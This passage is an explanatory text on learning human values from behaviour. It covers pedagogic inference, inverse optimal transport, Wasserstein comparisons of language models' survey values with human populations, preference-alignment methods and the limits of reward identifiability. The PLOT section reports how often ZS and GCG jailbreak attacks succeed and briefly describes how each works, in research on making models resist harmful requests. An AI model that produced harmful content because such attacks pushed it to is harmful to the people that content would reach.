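It also rests on the strong assumption that teacher and learner share their prior over values, their expectation of how often each action occurs, and the table of which actions fit which values. The result in the park depends on the expectation about actions, which is easy to overlook. Half of all people hold each value, and both sides expect each action half the time. Everyone with V1 has to take the pavement, and they account for all the expected pavement use, so everyone with V2 must walk on the grass. This is why the probability of V1 tends to 1 when someone takes the pavement. If both sides instead expected people to use the pavement three-quarters of the time,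 half of those with V2 could take it too, and the probability of V1 would stay at 2/3 after any number of rounds.

### When teacher and learner see things differently

No two people share exactly the same common ground. Wang and colleagues prove that the best plans change continuously with the priors and the table, so a small enough disagreement about either has only a small effect. When every entry in the table is positive, the plans also change smoothly enough that a teacher or learner who notices a discrepancy can correct for it without starting again.

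Continuity is a weak guarantee, however, because we can't tell from it how small the disagreement has to be. Suppose the learner in the park thinks people with V1 might occasionally stray onto the grass, and replaces the zero in its table with 0.01. After action 1, full mutual reasoning then gives V1 a probability of 0.91 instead of 1.

Disagreements reduce the learner's accuracy more when $\lambda$ is large, because the players then favour the best-fitting action more strongly. Suppose a teacher thinks that action 1 fits V1 slightly better (0.55 against 0.45) and that action 2 fits V2 better by the same margin, while the learner thinks the opposite. The table gives what Wang and colleagues call the cooperative index, the chance that the learner infers the right value, averaged over the two values.

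| $\lambda$ | Teacher and learner agree | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 |

At $\lambda=1$, neither their disagreement nor their communication has much effect, and their guesses are nearly random. As $\lambda$ grows, the same small disagreement leads to almost complete misunderstanding.

In simulations with 100 actions and 100 values, Wang and colleagues altered 3% of the entries in one player's table. Full mutual reasoning held up better than a single round as the alterations grew. But both players reasoned cooperatively by the same method, so the results don't cover learning from someone who isn't trying to teach.

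The evidence from people is thinner and concerns words, not values. In an experiment that Goodman and Stuhlmüller published in 2013, participants heard a statement such as "Some of the apples are red" about three apples and bet on how many were red. "Some" is literally true when all three are red, but a cooperative speaker would then have said "all", and people inferred that at least one apple wasn't red. The full model and a single round both reproduce this inference. For statements such as "Two of the apples are red", the full model gives the exact number, as people do, while a single round conveys the right number only half the time. This favours deeper reasoning only if people learn number words this way, and they could simply know that "two" means exactly two.

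### What a learner loses by assuming the wrong kind of teacher

A learner may expect a lesson from someone who is just getting on with her day, or treat a lesson as ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake can never turn out better than the second. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the literal and pedagogic person, let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the learners that expect them, and let $U$ be the payoff they share. Then

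$$U(H_0,R_1)\ \le\ U(H_0,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof has three steps. First, $R_0$ is the best reply to $H_0$, so $R_1$ can't do better with $H_0$. Second, $H_1$ is trying to teach $R_0$, so she does at least as well with it as $H_0$, who isn't. Third, $R_1$ is the best reply to $H_1$, so $R_0$ can't do better with $H_1$.

Suppose the robot in the park can later take a shortcut over the grass, which, to use invented numbers, is worth 1 if the grass is fine to walk on and −0.2 if it is off limits. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal learner still takes the shortcut, because its expected gain is 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.2, while the pedagogic learner stays off the grass. If they had seen her on the grass instead, both would take the shortcut.

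| Average payoff | She is teaching | She is just walking |
|---|---|---|
| The learner expects a lesson | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The learner expects ordinary behaviour | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A learner loses 0.15 if it expects a lesson from someone who is just walking, and 0.10 if it misses a lesson. The theorem doesn't establish which assumption the learner should make when it is unsure. Assuming that people are just walking risks the smaller loss, but expecting a lesson is better on average if more than 60% of people are teaching.

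Milli and Dragan tested both learners on data from sixty people, which Ho and co-authors had collected for a 2016 paper. Participants moved through small grids to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own as a bonus. This second group, who were teaching, visited more of the safe colours and often looped over safe tiles several times, which did not help them reach the goal.

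The learner had to identify the reward function from a demonstration. A pedagogic learner assumes that the demonstrator is teaching, while a literal learner assumes they aren't. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner was less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner was with people who were. The literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner with people who were teaching, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic learner gained nothing from its model of teaching, even though researchers had tuned that model to this experiment.

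One possible reason is that some participants in the teaching condition weren't teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pedagogic learner was still more accurate than the literal one, so the mix explains only part of the result. The real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

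A model that predicts behaviour better can still lead to worse inferences about values. Their proof uses nine observations. People with one set of values take action *a* twice and *b* once, and people with another take *b* twice and *c* four times. A model with exactly these frequencies gives the observed actions four times the probability that they have under a model that swaps the frequencies of *b* and *c* for the second group. But suppose the learner considers the two sets of values equally likely before seeing someone take action *b*. With the accurate model, it learns nothing from *b*. With the inaccurate model, it gives the second set a probability of 2/3, which matches the data. (The paper prints one exponent as 3, but the result holds only if it is corrected to 2.) The example depends on a wrong prior, because the second group is twice as common in the data. A learner that knew this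 would do better with the accurate model.

These results from sixty people on one kind of grid show that a more elaborate learner doesn't necessarily benefit from a person's intention to teach. They aren't enough to show that learners should always take behaviour literally. Milli and Dragan suggest putting the effort into robots that people find easier to teach.

### Inferring preferences from who ends up with whom

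Optimal transport finds the best coupling for given costs, and inverse optimal transport reverses this by looking for costs under which an observed coupling would be optimal. *Estimating matching affinity matrix under low-rank constraints* (2016) applies the inverse method to marriage, where the coupling is the table of who marries whom and a low cost means that two people suit each other. The method does not require anyone to be teaching. *Learning to Match via Inverse Optimal Transport* (2018) likens it to inverse reinforcement learning and stresses that matches depend on who is available as well as on what people want.

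Two invented towns illustrate this:

| Couples | Both prefer the city | Only the husband does | Only the wife does | Both prefer the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Town B | 64 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

In Town A, a fifth of country lovers have married a city lover, and in Town B a third have. The country lovers of Town B may just have fewer of their own kind to choose from, even if they seem less particular. The cross ratio allows for this. It is the product of the numbers of the two kinds of matched couples, divided by the product of the numbers of the two kinds of mixed couples, and it equals 16 in both towns. With $\lambda=1$ and a cost of zero for matched couples, the cost of a mixed marriage is $\log\sqrt{16}$, or 1.39, in either town.

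A coupling fixes only such cross ratios. If everyone in Town A came to find city lovers more attractive by the same amount, the table would stay the same, because it includes only married people and the number of city lovers hasn't changed. The method can therefore show which people suit each other, but not which people everybody finds attractive. *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport* (Chiu, Wang and Shafto, 2021) proves that the costs compatible with a coupling of $m$ rows and $n$ columns form a flat surface with $m+n-1$ dimensions. For migration between nine countries, the data would leave 17 of the 81 dimensions free.

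Chiu and colleagues place a posterior over the whole surface. If they observe the coupling without error, every set of costs on the surface fits it exactly, so only the prior makes some more probable than others. They draw samples by multiplying the rows and columns of $e^{-C}$ by random factors, which leaves every cross ratio unchanged, and accept or reject each move according to the prior.

They applied this to migration between nine European countries from 2002 to 2007. When they added 4% noise to one figure, the method recovered the original to within 1%. It did much worse when they removed a figure altogether:

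| True number of migrants | Predicted |
|---|---|
| 452 | 3,699 |
| 6,635 | 7,462 |
| 16,560 | 12,349 |

The paper gives the error in the first row as 26%, although the prediction is eight times too high. The researchers seem to have divided the error by about 12,500, the middle of the range from which they drew candidate values, instead of by the true value. The method is evidently good at correcting a figure that is almost right, but much less reliable at estimating one that nobody has observed.

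Other researchers narrow the possibilities by restricting the costs. *Inverse optimal transport* (2019), which also takes a Bayesian approach, considers costs that depend only on the separation between places in an ordering. This cuts the number of unknowns from $n^2-n$ to $2n-3$, or from 72 to 15 for nine countries. In *Well-Posedness and Efficient Algorithms for Inverse Optimal Transport with Bregman Regularization* (2025), Bao, Li and Yang prove that at most one set of costs fits if the costs are symmetric and each type's cost of matching with itself is zero, as in the two towns. They also bound how far an error in the coupling can shift the costs. The bound depends on the logarithms of the coupling's entries, so miscounting by one can matter far more for a rare kind of couple than for a common kind.

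Such restrictions help only if they hold. Chiu and colleagues simulated very slightly asymmetric costs and used them to test an algorithm that forces the costs to be symmetric. Its errors were about ten times as large as those of their own method, which doesn't require symmetry.

Bao and colleagues also prove that, with the entropy term, every coupling without zeros has a set of costs that reproduces it exactly. This would be true even of a table of marriages arranged by lottery, so a perfect fit is no evidence that people matched according to their preferences. A better test would be to estimate the costs in Town A and use them to predict the marriages in Town B.

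## Comparing the values of populations and models

Optimal transport can also measure how far apart two groups are in their values. Suppose researchers ask the people of two towns how important tradition is to them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone in Northfield answers 3, while half of Southfield answers 1 and the other half answers 5. A proposal to protect old customs would divide Southfield but hardly interest Northfield. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference, because both towns average 3.

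### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is based on the least total cost of turning one group's answers into the other's, where moving one answer from $x_i$ to $x_j$ costs $|x_i-x_j|^p$:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a coupling of the two groups, like the table of bread deliveries from bakeries to cafés. $W_1$ is the average distance that an answer moves. $W_2$ is the square root of the average squared distance, so long moves count for more. To turn Northfield into Southfield, everyone has to move two points, so both distances are 2. When answers lie on a single scale, the best coupling is easy to find by sorting each group from the lowest answer to the highest and matching people in that order.

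A common alternative is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$. It compares the two groups' shares answer by answer and takes no account of how far apart the answers are. Suppose three groups answer a question with "disagree", "neutral" or "agree", scored 1, 2 and 3:

| Group | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | KL divergence from A | $W_1$ from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
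| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.46 | 0.7 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1.46 | 1.4 |

Most of group A disagrees, most of B is neutral and most of C agrees. B and C are equally far from A by KL divergence, but C is twice as far as B by Wasserstein distance. KL divergence is also infinite if anyone in the first group gives an answer that nobody in the second group gives, as happens with Northfield and Southfield.

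For two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) on one scale, the squared distance has a simple form:

$$W_2^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

Suppose one group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Matching people in order pairs someone $z$ standard deviations above the first mean with someone $z$ standard deviations above the second. The first person is at $z$ and the second at $1+0.5z$, so they differ by $1-0.5z$. The squared difference averages $1+0.25=1.25$, because $z$ averages 0 and $z^2$ averages 1. The shift between the means contributes 1, or 80% of the total, and the difference in spread contributes 0.25. The distance between the groups is $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12.

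With several values, $\mu$ becomes a list of averages and $\Sigma$ a table of the spreads and correlations:

$$W_2^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

If the values are uncorrelated in both groups, the second term is just the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation.

The Gaussian form is convenient, but it can miss a split in a population's answers. Suppose half of one town answers 2 and half answers 4, while in another town three-quarters answer 3, an eighth answer 1 and an eighth answer 5. Both towns have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so the formula gives a distance of 0, even though everyone in one town would have to change their answer by a full point to match the other town's distribution.

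### How language models answer a values survey

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used the Gaussian form to compare large language models with people. They asked 106 models (23 closed and 83 open) 242 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which about 95,000 people answered between 2017 and 2022. Each model answered every question in 625 settings, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. The researchers then converted the answers of people and models into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They compared the models with the national populations in the survey and with five clusters of people who had similar scores.

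The two most different countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from the nearest country, and the difference in averages made up about 92% of the squared distance. The next table uses a simpler measure, the straight-line distance between a model's average scores and the average of all the human respondents. For comparison, the researchers report an average distance of 0.527 between people.

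| Model | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.945 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.890 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.764 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow, idealised set of values outside the range of human populations. I find the claim that these values fall outside the human range more convincing than the claim that they are narrow. Only 11 of the 21 models they compared varied less than the least varied country. More importantly, a country's spread comes from differences between people, while a model's spread comes from asking one model the same questions in different settings. One person who took the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a country.

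The size of the shift depends on how the researchers scored the answers. They had five language models decide which values each question measures, and four of the five also appear in the study's main comparison. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which Schwartz defines as concern for people one is close to, seems a much better fit.

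Unlike our calculation for Ana and Ben, the scoring formula for people also doesn't subtract each person's average rating. The second-largest human cluster, about a quarter of respondents, scores low on all ten values, as we would expect of people who rate everything low. A model that rates everything highly would look far from the human average even if its priorities were ordinary.

The effect of training depends on the method and the model. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions, changed the scores of every model family, but not reliably towards people. Among the 24 Qwen and Llama models with published before-and-after distances, 11 ended up closer to the human average and 13 further away. Qwen3 4B went from 6.36 to 0.85, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.70 to 7.74. (These distances come from a two-dimensional map of the scores, so they aren't comparable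 with those in the table.)

The researchers also compared two training methods on two smaller models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect in 19 of 20 combinations of model and value.

They then tried to predict which method would change each value with the least effort: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or further pre-training. On a separate dataset, their predictions were right in 14 of 20 cases. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so always predicting a prompt would have been more accurate.

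### Whether the answers predict what a model does

Zhang and colleagues measured models' answers but did not observe their actions, so they have only indirect evidence on whether survey scores predict behaviour. Most of that evidence suggests caution. With a suitable prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's score for power rose from 0.44 to 0.85. Descriptions of social norms significantly changed the scores for eight of the ten values, and asking models to reason step by step also changed their scores. A real task also includes a description of a situation, often a much longer one, so survey scores may not carry over to it.

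Some scores may generalise better than others, since universalism and benevolence changed little between settings while power, stimulation and hedonism changed a lot. But even stable answers could differ from behaviour, as people's answers to hypothetical survey questions often do. Researchers could test this directly by giving the models an online shopping task and checking whether those with higher universalism scores more often paid extra for the eco-friendly product. Without such a test, the scores measure how a model answers a questionnaire and are little evidence of what it will do.

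### Using transport to train models

Researchers also use optimal transport to change how a model behaves. They train the model on preference data, meaning examples that people preferred or rejected, so that its outputs match the preferred ones. This doesn't recover anyone's value system, because the training doesn't estimate how much weight a person puts on honesty or safety.

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, introduced one such method, AOT, in 2024. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

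$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is high if the model in training gives that answer a higher probability than the original model did. AOT aims for the rewards of preferred answers to stochastically dominate those of rejected answers. This means that the lowest preferred reward is at least as high as the lowest rejected one, and likewise at every other rank. Preferred rewards of 1, 3 and 5 have a higher average than rejected rewards of 0, 2 and 6, but they don't dominate them, because 5 is less than 6.

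In each batch of training data, the method sorts both sets of rewards and compares them in order. If $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest preferred and rejected rewards, the loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)})}\big)$$

Sorting gives the optimal coupling, as it did for the survey answers, but here training pushes the two distributions apart. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes this use of transport as a relaxation of dominance. A low loss doesn't guarantee dominance, because large gaps at most of the ranks can offset a small violation at another.

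This version of AOT doesn't need a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, which makes data easier to collect. But the preferred rewards can dominate overall even when the model ranks the answers to a particular prompt wrongly. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers have rewards of 1 and 3 on one prompt, and 5 and 0 on another. The sorted preferred rewards (1 and 5) dominate the rejected ones (0 and 3), although the rejected answer to the first prompt has the higher reward.

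Melnyk and colleagues tested AOT on Merlinite-7B, a small language model, using AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 questions against reference answers. The original model scored 17.1%. AOT raised this to 31.3% when trained without paired answers and 29.9% when trained with them, while DPO reached 27.4%. On six other benchmarks, AOT did about as well as the existing methods. The researchers warn that AOT may amplify biases in its training data and isn't enough to make a model safe. Mroueh reports in *Industrial Applications of Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* that AOT is now part of TRL, a widely available training library, and that companies use it in their own alignment work.

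### Transport between words

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PLOT*, apply transport to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. PLOT adds a penalty for the $W_1$ distance between these probabilities and a target distribution:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,W_1(Q_\theta,P_{\text{target}})$$

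To build the target, the researchers subtract each token's share of the rejected answers from its share of the preferred ones, then shift and rescale the differences to form a distribution. For example, if three tokens have differences of +0.02, +0.01 and −0.03, adding 0.03 to each gives 0.05, 0.04 and 0, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.56, 0.44 and 0.

This target is a strange way to represent what people prefer. Because the differences add up to zero, any token that is equally common in preferred and rejected answers gets a target probability of one divided by the size of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, "the" could get the same target as a token that appears in neither set. The target also stays the same whatever the sentence is about.

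In PLOT, the cost of moving probability from one token to another is meant to reflect their meanings. The model represents each token by an embedding, which is a vector of numbers, and PLOT sets the cost to the difference between the two vectors' lengths. This loses much of the information in the embeddings because it ignores direction. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have length 5, so the cost of moving probability between them is zero.

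PLOT nevertheless worked well in tests of whether attacks could get a model to produce harmful content. Zhu and colleagues added it to four training methods, including AOT, on three models and under six kinds of attack. It lowered the attackers' success rate in all 72 combinations. Here are some of the results for Llama 3.2 3B trained with DPO:

| Training | Attack success, ZS | Attack success, GCG |
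|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 8.46% | 30.08% |
| DPO with PLOT, all token changes equally costly | 4.91% | 27.25% |
| DPO with PLOT | 4.39% | 26.83% |

In the ZS attacks, a language model writes the test prompts, while GCG searches for text that makes the tested model comply. Most of the improvement remained when every token change had the same transport cost, so the embeddings contributed little. Replacing transport with KL divergence produced infinite values, which made training fail.

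DPO also lowered the model's score for general quality on a newer version of AlpacaEval, from 17.9% to 13.6%. Adding PLOT raised the score to 14.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. So PLOT made the model harder to misuse without noticeably changing the overall quality of its answers.

### Transport between videos

A robot that learns from video has to work out which parts of the picture matter. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, developed a method called RAPL for this, in three steps:

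1. A person ranks sets of three videos by how well they like the robot's behaviour.
2. The program adjusts the robot's visual features until the best video in each set is closer to the second-best than to the worst. It measures closeness by the cost of transporting the features of one video's frames to those of the other.
3. The robot then earns more reward the more cheaply its own frames can be matched to those of a video the person likes.

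In the first experiments, a simulated robot had to push objects to a goal. In one task the simulated user wanted it to avoid a forbidden area, and in another to push the objects together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL did as well on the avoidance task as a robot trained on the user's true reward. On the grouping task, it did better than both a method that learned a reward directly from the same rankings and one that learned from 500 demonstrations. Both of those methods gave high rewards to some behaviour the user disliked. Tian and colleagues also report good results in simulated object handling, including when the videos showed a different robot.

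A program, rather than real users, ranked the videos by a known reward function, so the tests can't show whether 150 rankings would be enough with people, who may be inconsistent or notice other details. The transport cost also doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf would match the same video played backwards unless the features showed which way the cup was moving.

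RAPL comes closest of the three methods to learning what a person cares about, but it learns which visual features matter and not why. Tian and colleagues mention someone who wants a robot to stay away from an expensive espresso machine. She may be worried about the cost of replacing it or afraid that somebody will get burnt. If she ranked the videos the same way in either case, the robot would learn the same rewards.

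## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

The examples of the espresso machine's owner and the coin players Tom and Una showed that different motives can lead to the same choices. In both cases, more data of the same kind would not reveal which motive is the real one, even though the observer knows how these people turn their values into choices. When the observer doesn't know how a person does this, far more explanations fit her choices, including some in which she hates everything she chooses.

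### When the observer knows how someone plans

A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. In the earlier example, Maya chooses between walking home through the park and along the street. Suppose an observer knows that her planner is softmax with a rationality parameter of 1. With rewards of 10 for home and −3 for the park, and a discount of 0.9 per step, the park route totals 6 and the street route 8.1, so she takes the street 89% of the time. From that percentage the observer can calculate that the street route is worth 2.1 more to her, but can't tell what produces the difference.

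Potential shaping, which Ng and co-authors introduced in 1999, changes the rewards without changing the behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it with a potential $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, which is 0 where the episode ends. The new reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

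$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Maya gets a discounted bonus for entering a state and gives it back on leaving. Over a whole trip these changes cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every route. The table shows two reshaped versions of her rewards. The first gives the park a potential of 5, and the second gives potentials of 8.1 to the junction, 10 to the park, and 9 and 10 to the two points along the street.

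| | True rewards | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction to park | −3 | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Park to home | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| End of street to home | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Park route, total | 6 | 6 | −2.1 |
| Street route, total | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

Maya enjoys the park in the first version, but in the second she dislikes it and doesn't care whether she gets home. The predicted probability that she takes the street is 89% in all three columns. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that, however rich the data, behaviour in one environment fixes the rewards for states and actions only up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards for things that never happen can also vary freely.

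Whether two simpler ambiguities arise depends on the planner. If Maya always took the best route, doubling all her rewards would not change her behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere would also fit it, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. Softmax rules out both, because zero rewards would make her choose each route half the time, and doubled rewards would send her along the street 98.5% of the time. But if the observer doesn't know her rationality parameter, the doubling remains ambiguous, since halving the parameter cancels it.

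Researchers can rule out many of these reward functions by adding an assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a maximum-entropy policy, and uses priors on sparsity and rank to narrow the set. A sparse reward function is zero almost everywhere. A single non-zero reward is enough to fit Maya's policy. It could be the −2.1 in the second version in the table, or a reward of 2.1 for the first step along the street. Researchers can't choose between these two by sparsity alone, and both are wrong because three of her true rewards aren't zero.

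### Which ambiguities are harmless

Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. The ambiguity here is tolerable for predicting Maya's choices at this junction, because every column of the table leads to the same prediction. It is not tolerable for finding out whether she likes the park, because that differs between columns. Skalse (2025) makes a similar point in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the inferred preferences must be the true ones if the aim is to understand what someone wants, but not if the aim is to imitate her.

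Different kinds of data leave different things open, even in unlimited amounts:

| Data from one environment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Softmax behaviour | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Softmax comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
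| Softmax comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | The scale too, and in some environments everything but the order and sign of the rewards |

Comparing short stretches is so informative because a stretch can be a single step or nothing. Suppose the observer asks Maya whether she would rather walk into the park or do nothing. She chooses the park 5% of the time with her true rewards and 82% of the time with the first reshaped version. Her answers would distinguish the two reward functions if she judged the step alone and ignored where it leads, which people may find hard.

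We can learn less about people's values from error-free comparisons than from noisy ones. Someone who always ranks three outcomes in the same order might value them at 3, 2 and 0 or at 3, 1 and 0. An even gamble between the best and the worst is worth 1.5 in both cases, so she should prefer the middle outcome to the gamble in the first case and the gamble in the second. If people's errors follow a softmax model, the error rate shows how far apart two outcomes are in value, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends on people's errors having exactly the assumed form.

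### What comes back when the environment changes

Suppose the council opens a lane that takes Maya from the junction to her door in one step. The lane is worth 10 to her and the street 8.1, so she chooses the lane over the street 87% of the time. A learner that had learned the second reshaped version would value both at zero and predict an even split. Shaping would still be harmless if the learner had also adjusted the reward for the new step, but it could not have known that reward, because nobody could take the step before the lane opened.

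Chance outcomes cause a similar problem. On another day Maya can walk, which is worth 2.5 to her, or take a bus on which she gets a seat half the time. A seat is worth 4 to her and standing 0, so the bus is worth 2 on average and she takes it 38% of the time. She would take it just as often if she valued standing at 4 and a seat at 0. If the chance of a seat rose to 90%, she would take the bus 75% of the time if she preferred sitting, but only 11% of the time if she preferred standing.

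Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. If the data allow reward to be moved between outcomes in this way, the learned reward for an action can be any number wherever the probabilities have changed. They note that the proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. Removing that dependence would not solve the problem in the bus example. If sitting and standing are separate states with their own rewards, shaping with potentials of 4 and −4 still swaps those rewards.

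Watching Maya on both buses solves the problem. If $x$ is the worth of a seat and $y$ the worth of standing, her choices give

$$0.5x+0.5y=2,\qquad 0.9x+0.1y=3.6$$

and the only solution is $x=4$, $y=0$. A second bus with the same odds would have added nothing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a general result of this type from 2022, which says that if the transition probabilities of the environments are linearly independent, the learned reward will transfer to new environments even if the data don't identify it completely.

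The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. A learner taught in the first world gets a reward function that works in both. If it is taught only in the second, it can fail in the first, because the second world's routes don't vary enough to show how the person trades one feature for another.

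### When the observer doesn't know how someone plans

All these remedies assume that the observer has the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour $\pi$ is the result of applying a planner $p$ to a reward function $R$, so $\pi=p(R)$.
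2. Observation can reveal $\pi$ at best. An observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation learns nothing from watching her further.
3. For every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$. One that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$ will do.
4. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
5. The reasonable pair, which matches human judgements about what people want and when they go wrong, is more complex than that.

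Neither behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations will therefore identify the reasonable pair. The example of the woman with the coins illustrates the absurd pairs. She chose B (3 for herself, 4 for the stranger) over A (4 for herself, 1 for the stranger). If she cares about both payoffs equally, A is worth 5 to her and B is worth 7.

| What she is like | Worth of A | Worth of B | How she chooses |
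|---|---|---|---|
| Generous and rational | 5 | 7 | Takes the highest |
| Hates every coin anyone gets, and always acts against her wishes | −5 | −7 | Takes the lowest |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes B regardless |
| Wants only to do whatever she in fact does | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest |
| Selfish, and always acts against her wishes | 4 | 3 | Takes the lowest |

More games would rule out the last row. Given a choice between (4, 1) and (3, 1), the generous woman takes the first option and the selfish woman who acts against her wishes takes the second. But no game can separate the other four rows if the rules about what she "in fact does" cover every game. Adding noise doesn't help either. In the softmax formula, someone who acts against her wishes has a negative rationality parameter, and $(-1)\times(-7)$ equals $1\times7$, so the first two women make the same mistakes equally often.

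An assistant that considers those two women equally likely can't help either of them. In a choice between (5, 1) and (3, 4), the options are worth 6 and 7 to the first woman and −6 and −7 to the second, so each option averages zero. Watching more behaviour won't change the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and co-authors that, whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

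### Does simplicity pick out the true pair?

A learner with many explanations for the same data normally prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Starting from the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour, one short instruction applies the planner to the reward to produce the behaviour, and another turns that behaviour into a planner that ignores its input, paired with a reward of zero. Describing the woman who wants nothing therefore takes at most a few more instructions than describing the simplest pair. The same argument covers the woman who wants to do whatever she does. Turning a reasonable pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs.

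Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true pair is written "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which these conversions are short. The assumption is mild, because changing "highest" to "lowest" is a tiny edit in any ordinary language.

Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability, however. If a prior halves the probability of a program for each extra bit, a pair that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more probable. So the fourth premise alone doesn't show that a simplicity prior would favour an absurd pair. That depends on the fifth premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture and support with mostly qualitative arguments. One is that a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits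 of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive values from behaviour despite centuries of trying.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that generates it might contain something like values and a planner, and the absurd pairs, which are built from that program, would then be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that a reasonable pair also determines which choices are mistakes, and a program that only reproduces behaviour doesn't need this information. Nobody has shown how much length this information adds. Even if it added none, the reasonable pair and its opposite would differ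 by only a few symbols, and which was shorter would depend on the language.

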